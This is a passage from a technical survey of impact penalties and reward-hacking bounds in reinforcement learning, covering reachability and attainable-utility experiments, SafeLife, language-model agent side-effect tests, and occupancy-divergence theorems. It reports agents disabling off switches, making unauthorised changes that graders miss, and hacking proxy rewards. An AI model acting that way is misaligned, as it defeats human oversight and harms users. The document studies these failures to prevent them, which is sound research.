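These measures all compare single states. Optimal transport offers a way to give whole distributions a similar sense of scale. It treats one distribution as a pile of sand that somebody has to reshape into the other, at a cost c(s,b) for each unit moved from s to b. The distance between two occupancy measures is the cost of the cheapest plan:

W(μ,ν) = min over plans T of Σ T(s,b) c(s,b),

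where T(s,b) is the amount moved from s to b, and the plan has to use up μ and produce ν. It stays finite even if the agent visits states that the baseline never does, as long as the costs are finite.

A designer could use a reachability measure as the transport cost in W. Suppose the baseline never changes the room, while the agent changes it at step 0 and so spends 0.9 of its discounted time in the changed room. With unreachability as the cost, the distance is 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.027 for the moved chair and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the broken vase. None of the papers on reachability connects it to W, but the two are closely related. If the baseline stays in a single state, all of the agent's occupancy has to be moved to that state, so only one transport plan is possible and W is the average of the ordinary state penalty over the agent's occupancy. If the baseline varies by chance, the plan can match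 the agent's broken-vase states with the baseline's, so an agent that behaves exactly like the baseline gets no penalty.

Nobody appears to have published an impact penalty of this kind, which would measure the transport distance from a baseline policy's occupancy using a cost based on how different the states are. Several methods come near it:

- *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning through Optimal Transport Theory* (2023) penalises the transport distance between the agent's state distribution and a target that the designer specifies in advance, and not the occupancy of a baseline policy. Zhu and colleagues caution that a poor target can push learning in the wrong direction.
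- *Offline Imitation from Observation via Primal Wasserstein State Occupancy Matching* (2023) minimises the transport distance between the state occupancies of an agent and an expert, with a distance between states as the cost. Its purpose is to copy the expert, so it has no separate task to trade off against the distance.
- *Distributionally-Constrained Policy Optimization via Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2021) does penalise departures from a baseline policy's occupancy. But its transport cost is the negative of the reward, and an ordinary divergence measures the departure.

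Side-effects research has so far used transport distances only to score agents. The side-effect score in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) is a transport distance, and *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) scores agents trained with attainable utility preservation in the same way. Both measure distance as the number of squares between cells, which may not match how hard the damage is to repair.

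### Harmful, neutral and good changes

A large change is not always a bad one, and none of these measures can tell the two apart by itself. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an AI runs a chemical plant and is rewarded for production and penalised for the mass of waste the plant releases. If one reaction gives off a kilogram of poison and an equally productive one gives off three kilograms of oxygen, the AI will choose the first because its waste weighs less. Raising λ strengthens that preference until the penalty becomes so large that the AI shuts the plant down.

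That penalty is cruder than relative reachability, but the same objection applies to both. Suppose a patient is either ill or well, and could still end up in either state. A permanent cure makes "ill" unreachable, and a permanent injury makes "well" unreachable. Each removes one of two states, so relative reachability is 0.5 for both. Counting only losses doesn't help, because the cure does remove an option, even though nobody wants it. Lindner and colleagues add that an agent that found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air ought to use it, but an impact penalty would discourage it from doing so.

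The measures' neutrality is partly deliberate. Turner and colleagues designed theirs for cases where the designer has specified the wrong reward, possibly without anyone noticing. If the agent remains able to achieve both a goal and its opposite, the mistake can still be corrected. This works well for a vase in a corridor, where waiting does little harm, but less well for a patient who needs the cure now.

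A designer can also put values into the measure. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states in relative reachability, with weights learned from human feedback. If "well" has a weight of 0.9 and "ill" a weight of 0.1, the cure incurs a penalty of 0.1 and the injury 0.9. A designer can do the same by choosing the auxiliary rewards in attainable utility or the costs in a transport distance. Lindner and colleagues reply that these values would have to be roughly right in every state the agent might bring about, and that a designer can misspecify them as easily as the original reward.

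## What happened when reachability and attainable-utility penalties were tested?

In the paper that introduced the sushi gridworld, Krakovna and colleagues tested each of three baselines (the starting state, inaction since the start, and stepwise inaction) with each of three deviation measures (unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility). They also varied whether to discount reachability (γᵣ = 0.99 or 1) and whether to penalise only losses or all changes. They left out undiscounted attainable utility because of convergence problems.

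The agents used tabular Q-learning, which stores an estimate of future reward for every action in every state. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, exploring gradually less over the first 9,000 and not at all in the last 1,000. Results were averaged over 20 random seeds. The agents estimated reachability from the moves they had seen, but they used a perfect model of the world to work out what would have happened if they had done nothing. A performance score hidden from the agents measured whether they did the task safely, with 1 for the desired behaviour and 0 for the behaviour the gridworld was designed to detect.

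| Baseline | Deviation measure | Sushi | Vase on belt | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Unreachability | pass | pass | fail |
| Starting state | Relative reachability | fail | pass | pass |
| Starting state | Attainable utility | fail | pass | pass |
| Inaction | Unreachability | pass | pass only if undiscounted | fail |
| Inaction | Relative reachability | pass | pass only if undiscounted and counting losses only | pass |
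| Inaction | Attainable utility | pass | fail (mixed if counting losses only) | pass |
| Stepwise inaction | Unreachability | pass | pass | fail |
| Stepwise inaction | Relative reachability | pass | pass | pass |
| Stepwise inaction | Attainable utility | pass | pass | pass |

An agent with no penalty scores 0.8 on the sushi test, 0.98 on the vase test and 0 on the box test. Only the box test therefore checks whether a penalty prevents damage, while the other two check whether it causes new problems.

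Two of the passes are surprising. The first is that unreachability with the starting-state baseline did not make the agent take the sushi. Nothing the agent does can bring back the starting state, so the penalty is always at its maximum of 1 and does not affect which route the agent chooses. Unreachability fails the box test for the same reason.

The other surprise is that relative reachability can avoid offsetting even with the inaction baseline. If reachability is undiscounted and only losses count, taking the vase off the belt incurs no penalty, because the agent can still put it back. With discounting, the states with a broken vase are a few steps further away than in the baseline, which is enough to make the agent put the vase back. The agent also puts it back if all changes count, because a whole vase keeps states within reach that the baseline has lost. Attainable utility avoided offsetting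 in some runs when it counted only losses. Krakovna and colleagues think this was probably a convergence problem.

The researchers chose the penalty weight separately for each penalty in each gridworld, trying eight values from 0.1 to 300 and keeping the one with the highest hidden score. The failures are convincing because none of the eight weights prevented them. The passes make the penalties look more useful than they would be in practice, because a designer who had the hidden score could train the agent on it directly.

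Krakovna and colleagues also ran an off-switch test, in which the episode ends before the agent reaches its goal unless the agent disables the switch. With the inaction baseline, agents penalised for all changes in reachability or attainable utility left the switch alone, while agents penalised only for losses disabled it. Agents with an unreachability penalty also left it alone, as did every agent with the starting-state baseline. The difference between penalising losses and penalising all changes did not appear in another gridworld, where an interrupted agent gets stuck instead of the episode ending. The result depends on how the designer represents being switched off. Krakovna and colleagues had no off-switch results for the stepwise baseline, because their method for calculating rollouts assumes a deterministic world.

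### Attainable utility in five gridworlds

In "Conservative Agency", Turner and colleagues tested the stepwise baseline with an off switch. They used five gridworlds, each with one side effect to avoid: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a human who paces back and forth, disabling the off switch, putting a rescued vase back on its conveyor belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a human. The agent earns 1 for completing its task, and a hidden score deducts 2 for the side effect. In the off-switch world, the agent can reach the goal only by disabling the switch, so the best outcome is to leave the switch alone and never reach the goal.

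The agents with an attainable-utility penalty used 30 random auxiliary rewards, with λ = 0.67 and a discount factor of 0.996 in all five worlds. One agent learned everything by trial and error over 6,000 episodes. The others used the auxiliary values it learned and planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model.

| Agent | Crate | Human | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
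| Attainable utility, full version | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Same, with starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Same, with inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Same, counting losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Same, without model or rollouts | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability (inaction baseline, losses only) | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

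The full version of attainable utility compares each action with doing nothing at that step, counts all changes, and uses rollouts. Removing any one of these features made the agent fail at least one test. The comparison is weak evidence about relative reachability as a measure, though, because Turner and colleagues tested it with an inaction baseline and counted only losses. Its two failures match those of attainable utility with these choices. They expect relative reachability to pass all five tests with the design choices they used for the full version of attainable utility, but they did not test this. Their expectation is consistent with Krakovna and colleagues' results, in which both measures passed all three main tests with the stepwise baseline.

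The two papers report different results for the starting-state baseline. In Krakovna and colleagues' test, every agent that used it left the off switch alone, while Turner and colleagues' agent disabled the switch unless the penalty weight λ was above 1. The choice of weights may explain the difference. Krakovna and colleagues could choose any of their eight weights for this test, but Turner and colleagues could not raise λ above 1 without making the agent useless in other tests. This is because reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can obtain no auxiliary reward. The scaled penalty for this is exactly λ, so reaching the goal is worth 1 − λ, or 0.33 at their setting.

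Turner and colleagues also found that five random auxiliary rewards were enough to protect the crate. They take this as evidence that what an agent can attain under one reward is correlated with what it can attain under others. If goals were mostly unrelated, a designer would expect to draw a very large number of rewards before finding one that protected the crate.

### Future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents less help in their tests of the future-task bonus. The agent estimated the effect of doing nothing from its own experience, and assumed that nothing would change in states where it had never tried doing nothing. They set the weight of the bonus to the highest value that still let the agent complete its task (or earn at least 90% of the reward, for the approximate agents described below). A designer could follow this rule in practice because it doesn't require a hidden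 score.

The tests reused the sushi and box worlds and added a vase on the shortest path to the goal. They also included two harder puzzles, called Soko-coin, with two or three boxes and the same number of coins. The agent can collect the coins faster if it pushes boxes into places from which it can never retrieve them. Coins disappear when collected, so even a careful agent has to do something irreversible.

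The exact agents stored their estimates in tables. The approximate agents used a small neural network that estimates how quickly the agent could get from a given state to a given goal. In the results below, the sushi column gives the average number of times per episode that the agent interfered, and the other columns give the average number of side effects.

| Bonus | Sushi | Vase on path | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
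|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility (return to the start only) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, no baseline, approximate | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, with baseline, approximate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

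The exact bonus with a baseline made no mistakes where it could run, but an environment with three boxes and three coins was already too large for it to run. The approximate version ran there but still left about a third of the side effects. Reversibility helped only when the agent could do its task without irreversible actions.

None of these worlds tests for offsetting, even though the method uses the inaction baseline, which led to offsetting on the conveyor belt. The vase here stands still in a corridor, so the experiments also don't test Krakovna and colleagues' solution, which was to have the task reward protect the rescued vase.

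### What small worlds can show

Gridworlds are useful for exposing faults in a penalty's definition. In the future-task experiments, every exact agent learned the best possible policy for the reward it received. When such an agent takes the sushi, the cause is therefore the reward rather than poor learning, and a more capable agent with the same penalty would take it too. In a complicated world, it would be much harder to tell a bad incentive from a badly trained agent.

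Passing these tests is weaker evidence than failing them. Each gridworld has one or two kinds of side effect, which the researchers knew about when they designed the penalty, but an impact penalty is meant to catch damage that nobody thought of. Krakovna and colleagues call avoiding these particular faults "a bare minimum" and do not claim to have solved the problem. A perfect simulator also removes the need to predict what would have happened without the agent, which is one of the hardest parts of the problem. If those predictions were wrong, the penalty would compare the agent's effects with the wrong baseline.

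### SafeLife

SafeLife, the test suite based on Conway's Game of Life, was an attempt to overcome these limits. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley describe levels in which the agent adds or removes living cells on a board of 26 by 26 squares. It must create cells in marked squares or remove red cells, then leave through an exit. The board also contains green patterns that are unrelated to the task and easily disturbed. Some levels have spawners, which produce yellow cells at random. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on one set and test it on another.

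Wainwright and Eckersley did not test relative reachability or attainable utility, which they thought needed more research before they could be used in worlds this large. They trained agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and tried a simple penalty of λ for every cell that differed from its starting value. On boards where nothing else was moving, the penalty made agents somewhat safer but worse at their tasks. In the creation task, raising λ from 0 to 1 reduced the damage to green patterns from 35% to 21% of the possible maximum, while the share of the task completed fell from 48% to 42%. At λ = 2, damage was 13% and completion was 27%.

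The penalty backfired when the board contained spawners. In the removal task with λ = 0.5, disturbance to yellow cells rose from 9%, about what chance alone produces, to 91%, because the agents destroyed new cells to keep the board as it had been at the start. The average episode grew from 131 steps to 988, with a limit of 1,000. This is the sushi problem again, in an environment that wasn't designed to test for it. In a third task, where the agent only had to find the exit, even λ = 0.1 reduced its success rate from 64% to 6.7% without making it any safer.

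Six months later, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tried attainable utility in SafeLife, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. The gridworlds in "Conservative Agency" had dozens of states, but these levels had billions, so the agent could not learn useful values for a reward that gave each state its own random number. They let it learn an auxiliary reward instead:

1. The agent acts at random for 100,000 steps and records what it sees.
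2. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, learns to summarise each screen as a single number. That number becomes the only auxiliary reward.
3. The agent spends a million steps learning how much of this auxiliary reward it could obtain after each action.
4. It trains on the real task for another 3.9 million steps, with a penalty for actions that change the attainable auxiliary reward compared with doing nothing. λ rises gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

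The procedure needs no simulator, and nobody tells the agent that green cells matter. The comparison below is with unpenalized PPO, after five million training steps (six million for the third task).

| Task | Side effects, relative to PPO | Reward, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | 28% | somewhat higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Create cells, more green patterns | 63% | lower |
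| Create cells, with spawners | 39% | 111% |

Attainable utility's most impressive result was in the task with spawners, because a penalty on differences from the starting board usually left the agent with no reward there. On the other boards, where nothing moved by itself, this simpler penalty was highly competitive. It caused fewer side effects than attainable utility in both the removal task and the harder creation task, though it earned less reward.

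The method was fragile. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tuned its settings only on the easiest creation task. In a separate series of experiments on that task, the agent with default settings caused just over half as many side effects as PPO, compared with 28% in the earlier experiments. Agents trained and were tested on the same set of randomly generated levels, usually eight, and results varied from set to set. Side effects tended to increase with the number of levels, although one version, which summarised each screen as 16 numbers, still reduced them when every episode used a new level. Raising the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

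Adding more auxiliary rewards made the results worse, the opposite of what "Conservative Agency" had found. This surprised Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, who could not say why a single reward worked so well. They suspect that breaking patterns lowers what the agent can attain under most rewards, so one is usually enough. But they also suspect that the penalty may have guided the agent towards its task, since agents with the penalty sometimes learned faster than agents without it. If so, part of the improvement has little to do with keeping options open. The experiment shows that the penalty can work without a simulator in a large and partly random world, but it is weaker evidence for the theory behind the penalty.

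*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) also used SafeLife, because most earlier work on side effects had relied on gridworlds simple enough for an agent to store every value in a table.

### Continuous control

Simulated robots pose a further difficulty for relative reachability because their positions and speeds vary continuously and leave no finite list of states to count. The closest thing to a test predates all the experiments above and measures something simpler. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies together so that robots could practise without a person resetting the environment after every attempt. The forward policy attempts the task, then the reset policy tries to undo it and is rewarded for reaching states that are likely at the start of an episode.

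The reset policy's value estimate also serves as a safety check. If the reward is 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, the value is the estimated probability of getting back to the starting state. Before the forward policy takes an action, the program checks the estimate for that action and, if it is too low, blocks the action and hands control to the reset policy. If the reset policy fails several times in a row, a person has to step in, which Eysenbach and colleagues call a hard reset. The safety check is a form of unreachability with a starting-state baseline, applied as a constraint instead of a penalty.

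The experiments used five simulated tasks. Two were fully reversible: catching a ball in a cup and inserting a peg in a hole. In the other three, a robot arm could push a puck out of its own reach, and a running cheetah and a two-legged walker could fall off a cliff. On the pushing task, the method learned more slowly than ordinary training but eventually earned the same reward with half as many hard resets. On the cheetah task, it needed about a tenth as many hard resets as ordinary training and earned substantially more reward, apparently because the cheetah spent less time stuck at the bottom of the cliff.

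On the pushing task, hard resets fell sharply when the reset policy was allowed more attempts. A single attempt reduced them by 64% compared with ordinary training. Four attempts reduced them by another factor of 2.5, for a total reduction of about 86%, while the reward fell by less than a quarter.

Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that a count of hard resets is only a rough guide to side effects, because it treats a broken wine glass and a puck out of reach as equally bad. They also wrote the reset rewards by hand for each task, using measures such as the puck's distance from its starting point or whether the walker was upright. A robot that broke something the reset reward left out would therefore pass the check. The method also assumes that the agent can return to the start from at least one state where the task is complete, which rules out tasks such as making an omelette. The reversibility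 bonus in the future-task experiments is based on the same idea and failed in the box and coin puzzles for this reason.

Eysenbach and colleagues named real robots as the next step. No one seems to have published a later test of relative reachability or attainable utility in continuous control, so it is still unknown whether either would work there.

### Tests of language-model agents

Most recent experiments on side effects involve language models that act through software tools, such as email, calendars and databases. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the attainable-utility penalty for these agents, but replaces the auxiliary values with scores from weaker models and adjusts the penalty's weight as the agent works. Other researchers have mainly measured the damage these agents cause.

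*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that 11 leading models made changes the user had not authorised in 15.2% of runs across 201 simulated office tasks. The figure was 12.8% among runs that achieved the user's goal, so checking only for success would have missed most of the problem. The risk was highest when instructions were ambiguous, but models still caused damage in 8.4% of runs on tasks with clear instructions, where the hazard lay in how the data fitted together.

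The programs that grade such tasks can miss the damage. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) took correct solutions to tasks from two popular benchmarks and added an unrequested change. In one AppWorld task, the agent must request payment from three coworkers who haven't paid for a dinner. The benchmark's tests passed a run that sent one of the requests twice. When called once after the agent had submitted a form, WorkArena's checker passed all 36 valid runs in which the agent filled in an extra field. When Abrich instead left out part of the work or entered a wrong value, neither benchmark passed a run with an incorrect result.

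Three published methods use AppWorld's tests as a training reward, so the duplicate request would receive full reward under them. Like the box-moving robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, their agents would not be penalized for a side effect that the reward leaves out. Abrich's remedy, which is narrower than an impact penalty, adds one test per task type to count the new records. These tests caught every duplicate and passed every correct run, but somebody has to think of the side effect and write the test.

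In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych try to save some of that work by labelling tools instead of tasks. Each tool's label shows whether it only reads data, changes data in a way that can be corrected, or does something final, such as deleting a file or sending an email. A program can then replay any run and check that the user confirmed every final action, that the agent never repeated an action that has a new effect each time, and that it read the current data before changing them. This is close to the distinction between reversible and irreversible changes, but people label the tools in advance, so nobody has to compute reachability.

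Before training, a small model deleted or sent things without confirmation 94 times on the main test. Fine-tuning on good examples raised its success rate from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task, and from 74% to 83% in an online shop whose tools it had never seen. Its caution only partly carried over to the new tools, because it had learned to associate asking for confirmation with particular tool names. Kovalenko and Redchych also tried training the model to avoid specific bad actions, the closest thing in their study to a penalty, but this added nothing to what it had learned from good examples.

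*Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) also concerns reachability. It tests whether agents notice that reading a record can remove an option they will need later. It uses 60 small worlds, each with a program that calculates the best possible play. In some worlds the agent should leave a record unread, in others it has to read it, and in the rest the record is worth reading despite what the agent loses. Under Kovalenko and Redchych's labels, reading changes nothing, so a rule based on those labels would miss this side effect. A penalty on lost options would register it, provided the agent could work out what it was about to lose.

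## When does staying close to the baseline's occupancy guarantee a good result?

The experiments so far tested particular penalties in particular environments. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a general theorem for occupancy penalties, which gives a lower bound on how much true reward an agent gains over the baseline policy. The bound depends on the agent's gain in proxy reward, the chi-squared divergence of its occupancy from the baseline's, and the correlation between the proxy and true rewards.

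### Correlated proxies

A theorem of this kind has to assume that the proxy is reasonable. An agent trained on the negative of the true reward will do badly, but few people would call that reward hacking, because the negative was never a sensible proxy. Skalse and colleagues found that a proxy no policy can hack must be the true reward in different units. Other researchers assume that the proxy and true rewards never differ by more than a fixed amount. Laidlaw and colleagues reject that too, because in realistic cases the difference can be arbitrarily large in some states.

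Laidlaw and colleagues start from how designers choose proxies. A designer usually has typical behaviour in mind and picks a measure that tracks the goal under that behaviour. When people drive normally, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. The link breaks when cars block the on-ramps, but human drivers hardly ever do that. Their definition therefore requires the proxy and true rewards to be correlated only over the states and actions of the baseline policy.

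Write π₀ for the baseline policy, ν for its occupancy, R for the true reward and R̃ for the proxy. Subtract from each reward its average under the baseline, and divide by its standard deviation σ under the baseline:

Z = (R − J(π₀,R)) / σ_R  and  Z̃ = (R̃ − J(π₀,R̃)) / σ_R̃.

The proxy is r-correlated if Σ ν(s,a) Z(s,a) Z̃(s,a) = r for some r > 0. Here r is the ordinary correlation coefficient, so r = 1 means that the rewards differ at most in scale and offset.

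Laidlaw and colleagues use a world with four states in one of their proofs. With r = 0.8, it looks like this:

| State | Baseline's share of time | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.45 | 1 | 1 |
| Bad | 0.45 | −1 | −1 |
| Undervalued | 0.05 | 1 | −1 |
| Overvalued | 0.05 | −1 | 1 |

Both rewards average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. They agree 90% of the time and have opposite signs 10% of the time, so their correlation is r = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

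### The theorem and its proof

Let G be the agent's gain in true reward over the baseline, and G̃ its gain in proxy reward, each in standard deviations. The theorem is that

G ≥ (1/r) [G̃ − √((1−r²) χ²(μ‖ν))]

for every policy whose occupancy μ stays within the baseline's support. The proof takes four steps.

1. Standardise both rewards. Under the baseline, Z and Z̃ average 0 and have a variance of 1. Under the agent's occupancy, Z averages G and Z̃ averages G̃.
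2. Take the part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain, U = Z̃ − rZ. Under the baseline it averages 0, and its variance is 1 + r² − 2r·r = 1 − r².
3. Under the agent's occupancy, U averages G̃ − rG. Since its baseline average is 0, this equals Σ (μ − ν) U. Split each term into √ν·U and (μ − ν)/√ν. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the square root of one sum of squares times the other. Here the sums of squares are 1 − r² and the chi-squared divergence.
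4. So G̃ − rG is at most √((1−r²)χ²), and rearranging gives the theorem.

With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1.5 and a chi-squared divergence of 4, the subtracted term is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the guaranteed gain is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 standard deviations of true reward. If the same proxy gain came with a divergence of 9, the bound would be −0.375. The agent might still do well, but the theorem would no longer rule out a loss.

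| Correlation r | Bound at chi-squared 4 | Bound at chi-squared 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.17 | −1.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.10 | −0.92 |
| 0.8 | 0.375 | −0.375 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

A poorer proxy (lower r) gives a lower bound. Lowering r increases the factor 1/r, but it also enlarges the subtracted term, which always outweighs that increase. By the same inequality, G̃ cannot exceed √χ², so the bound is at most (1 − √(1−r²))/r times √χ². This multiplier is 0.5 for r = 0.8 and 0.15 for r = 0.3.

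In the world with four states, an agent that moves 0.2 of its time from "bad" to "good" raises both the proxy and the true reward by 0.4. Its chi-squared divergence from the baseline is 0.18, and the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.18. Another agent moves 0.03 of its time from "undervalued" to "overvalued", which raises the proxy by 0.06 and lowers the true reward by 0.06. Its divergence is 0.036, and the theorem guarantees only that the true reward falls by no more than 0.07. The guarantee is weaker for the second agent because the rewards disagree only in states the baseline rarely visits, where a shift of the same size adds more to the divergence.

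Dropping the parts that do not depend on the agent turns the bound into a training objective:

maximise J(π,R̃) − λ √χ²(μ‖ν), with λ = σ_R̃ √(1−r²).

The baseline policy has a bound of exactly zero, so a policy that maximises the objective has a bound of at least zero and cannot have hacked its reward. An imperfectly trained policy is also safe if its bound is at least zero. A designer with a trustworthy value of r can check this without observing the agent's true reward. If the baseline is close to the best possible policy, the same inequality shows that the trained policy will also be close to the best possible policy. When both rewards depend only on the state, the theorem also holds for state occupancy.

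### When the theorem promises nothing

The agent may visit only states that the baseline visits. If the only way to improve is to do something the baseline never does, no policy that meets the theorem's conditions can improve on the baseline.

Even within the baseline's support, the bound may never rise above zero. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every r between 0 and 1 there is a world where some policy improves both rewards but every permitted policy has a bound of zero or less. Their example for r = 0.5 has three kinds of step, and the baseline spends a third of its time on each. The last column shows an alternative to the true reward, added here for comparison.

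| Step | True reward | Proxy reward | Rival reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The agent can replace B steps with A steps but cannot avoid C. If it replaces every B step, true reward rises by 0.82 standard deviations and proxy reward by 0.41, but the bound is −0.60. Replacing only some shrinks the proxy gain and the penalty in proportion, so the bound stays negative and the agent maximizes the objective by copying the baseline.

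That caution is reasonable because a designer who knows only the proxy and r can't tell which reward is the true one. The rival reward also has a correlation of 0.5 with the proxy, and under it the same change would lose 0.41 standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that for every r there is a world where the bound can be positive and maximising it gives the best policy for the true reward. They found no general condition that separates the two kinds of world, and rely on experiments to show that the bound is often useful.

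The designer must also know r. Laidlaw and colleagues show that, for a proxy learned from ratings, r is at least 1 − ε if the proxy's mean squared error under the baseline is at most ε times the true reward's variance. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, by Liu, Sun and Zheng, suggests having people label a sample of the baseline's steps with the true reward and calculating a confidence interval for r. With 100 independent labels and a sample correlation of 0.8, the 95% interval runs from 0.72 to 0.86. If r is at the lower end, the guarantee falls from 0.375 to about 0.15.

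Such an interval can be badly wrong if the rewards disagree mainly in rare states. Suppose both rewards are 1 half the time and −1 the other half, except in one step in a thousand, where the true reward is −30 and the proxy is 1. The actual correlation is 0.70. A sample of 100 steps has a 90% chance of missing the rare ones, and would then show a perfect correlation. The designer would set λ to zero, and the agent could seek out the steps the sample missed.

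In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) describe this problem for language models trained against an automated judge. A judge can agree with experts on typical outputs but overrate a few rare ones, and expert labels on the typical outputs seldom reveal the error. They recommend labelling outputs that a model might produce more often after training. In tests on clinical notes and on sycophancy, correcting the judge with these labels reduced reward hacking, but correcting it with labels on the original model's outputs did not.

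### Training against the worst possible reward

Liu and colleagues start from the same definition but consider every reward that the true reward could be. Their objective is

max over π of min over R in 𝓡 of J(π,R),

where 𝓡 contains all rewards that have correlation r with the proxy under the baseline, with a fixed mean and standard deviation. The choice of mean and standard deviation changes the scores but not the ranking of policies, so they use 0 and 1.

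For a given policy, the worst reward has an exact formula:

R*(s,a) = r Z̃ − √(1−r²) · (μ/ν − 1 − G̃ Z̃) / √(χ² − G̃²).

The first part follows the proxy as closely as r requires. The second part is low for state-action pairs that the agent visits more often than the baseline, beyond what the pursuit of proxy reward explains. The agent's return under R* is then the least it can gain if the true reward belongs to 𝓡:

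G ≥ r G̃ − √(1−r²) √(χ² − G̃²).

For r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1.5 and a divergence of 4, the bound is 1.2 − 0.6 × √1.75 = 0.406, compared with 0.375 from the earlier theorem. The improvement comes from subtracting G̃² from the divergence. A proxy gain of G̃ requires a chi-squared divergence of at least G̃², and that part of the change in occupancy is in the direction of the proxy reward.

The new bound is never lower, but a little algebra shows that both bounds are positive under exactly the same condition:

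G̃/√χ² > √(1−r²).

With r = 0.8, both theorems guarantee an improvement if the agent gains at least 0.6 standard deviations of proxy reward for each unit of √χ². However, they can rank the policies that meet this condition differently. Suppose one policy has a proxy gain of 1 at a χ² of 1, and another has a gain of 1.65 at a χ² of 4. The earlier bound is 0.50 for the first policy and 0.56 for the second, while the new bound is 0.80 for the first and 0.64 for the second. Training against the worst reward would therefore favour the first policy, which stays closer to the baseline.

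Neither theorem applies outside the baseline's support. A correlation measured under the baseline doesn't constrain the reward in states the baseline never visits, so the worst-case reward there can be arbitrarily low. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that allowing every correlated reward can make an agent too cautious, and that the worst-case reward function may be one that nobody would plausibly want.

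They therefore offer a version for designers who know more about the true reward. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as commute time, speed and acceleration in traffic, and that no weight is negative. In the example with steps A, B and C, only two rewards have the required mean, standard deviation and correlation: the true one and its rival. A designer who knows that A is at least as good as B can exclude the rival. The guaranteed result of replacing B with A then improves from a loss of 0.41 to a gain of 0.82.

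The weights of the worst reward also show which features the agent's policy neglects, and so where the proxy needs correcting. Liu and colleagues get a simple formula for these weights by first transforming the features to be uncorrelated and have equal variance under the baseline. They then require the transformed weights to be non-negative, which generally isn't the same as requiring the original weights to be non-negative. The calculation also needs a baseline whose behaviour varies enough to distinguish the features. The guarantee no longer holds if the true reward depends on a feature missing from the list.

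### Why similar actions are not enough

Laidlaw and colleagues use the four-state world to prove that action-distribution penalties offer no comparable guarantee. An agent in the "undervalued" state can move to the "overvalued" one, from which it never returns. When γ is 0.99, a baseline that moves with a probability of 1% per step divides its time in these two states equally. If the agent raises the probability to 2%, the "overvalued" state's share of that time rises from 50% to about 67%.

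The action distributions barely differ. The KL divergence between them is 0.02 ln(0.02/0.01) + 0.98 ln(0.98/0.99), or about 0.004 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) per visit to the "undervalued" state. With r = 0.8, the proxy return rises by 0.033, the true return falls by 0.033, and the average action penalty is 0.00013. The change therefore raises the penalised objective unless λ exceeds about 250.

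A larger weight does not solve the problem in general. If γ is 0.999 and the probabilities are 0.1% and 0.2%, the shares of time are almost the same, but λ must now exceed about 2,600. Laidlaw and colleagues show that for every r below 1, any penalty in the family that includes KL and chi-squared, and any fixed way of scaling it, there is some world where a policy scores better than the baseline but earns less true reward.

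A penalty on occupancy detects the change. The chi-squared divergence over states is 0.011, so with the recommended λ of 0.6 the penalty is 0.063, nearly twice the proxy gain. Under the theorem, the loss could be as large as 0.037. Liu and colleagues' bound is 0.033, which is exactly what the agent loses.

In the proof, the action penalty is fixed before the world is chosen, so the proof doesn't rule out setting the penalty based on γ. In any world, the KL divergence between state-action occupancies is at most 1/(1−γ) times the average action penalty. A designer who knows γ can therefore limit the drift in occupancy by multiplying the action penalty by 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, this makes the penalty 100 times as large, which would be 100 times stricter than necessary in a world where actions don't affect later states.

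### Chatbots and agents

Penalties on actions and on occupancy coincide in any task that lasts a single step, including a chatbot's task when its whole reply counts as one action. This holds for KL, chi-squared and other divergences of the same family.

A designer can also treat each token, a word or piece of a word, as a separate action, with the text so far as the state. For KL divergence, the occupancy and action penalties still agree if the action penalties are summed over the reply with the usual discounting instead of averaged. Only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text, so the state records every earlier choice, and the occupancy penalty equals 1/(1−γ) times the average action penalty, which is otherwise only an upper limit.

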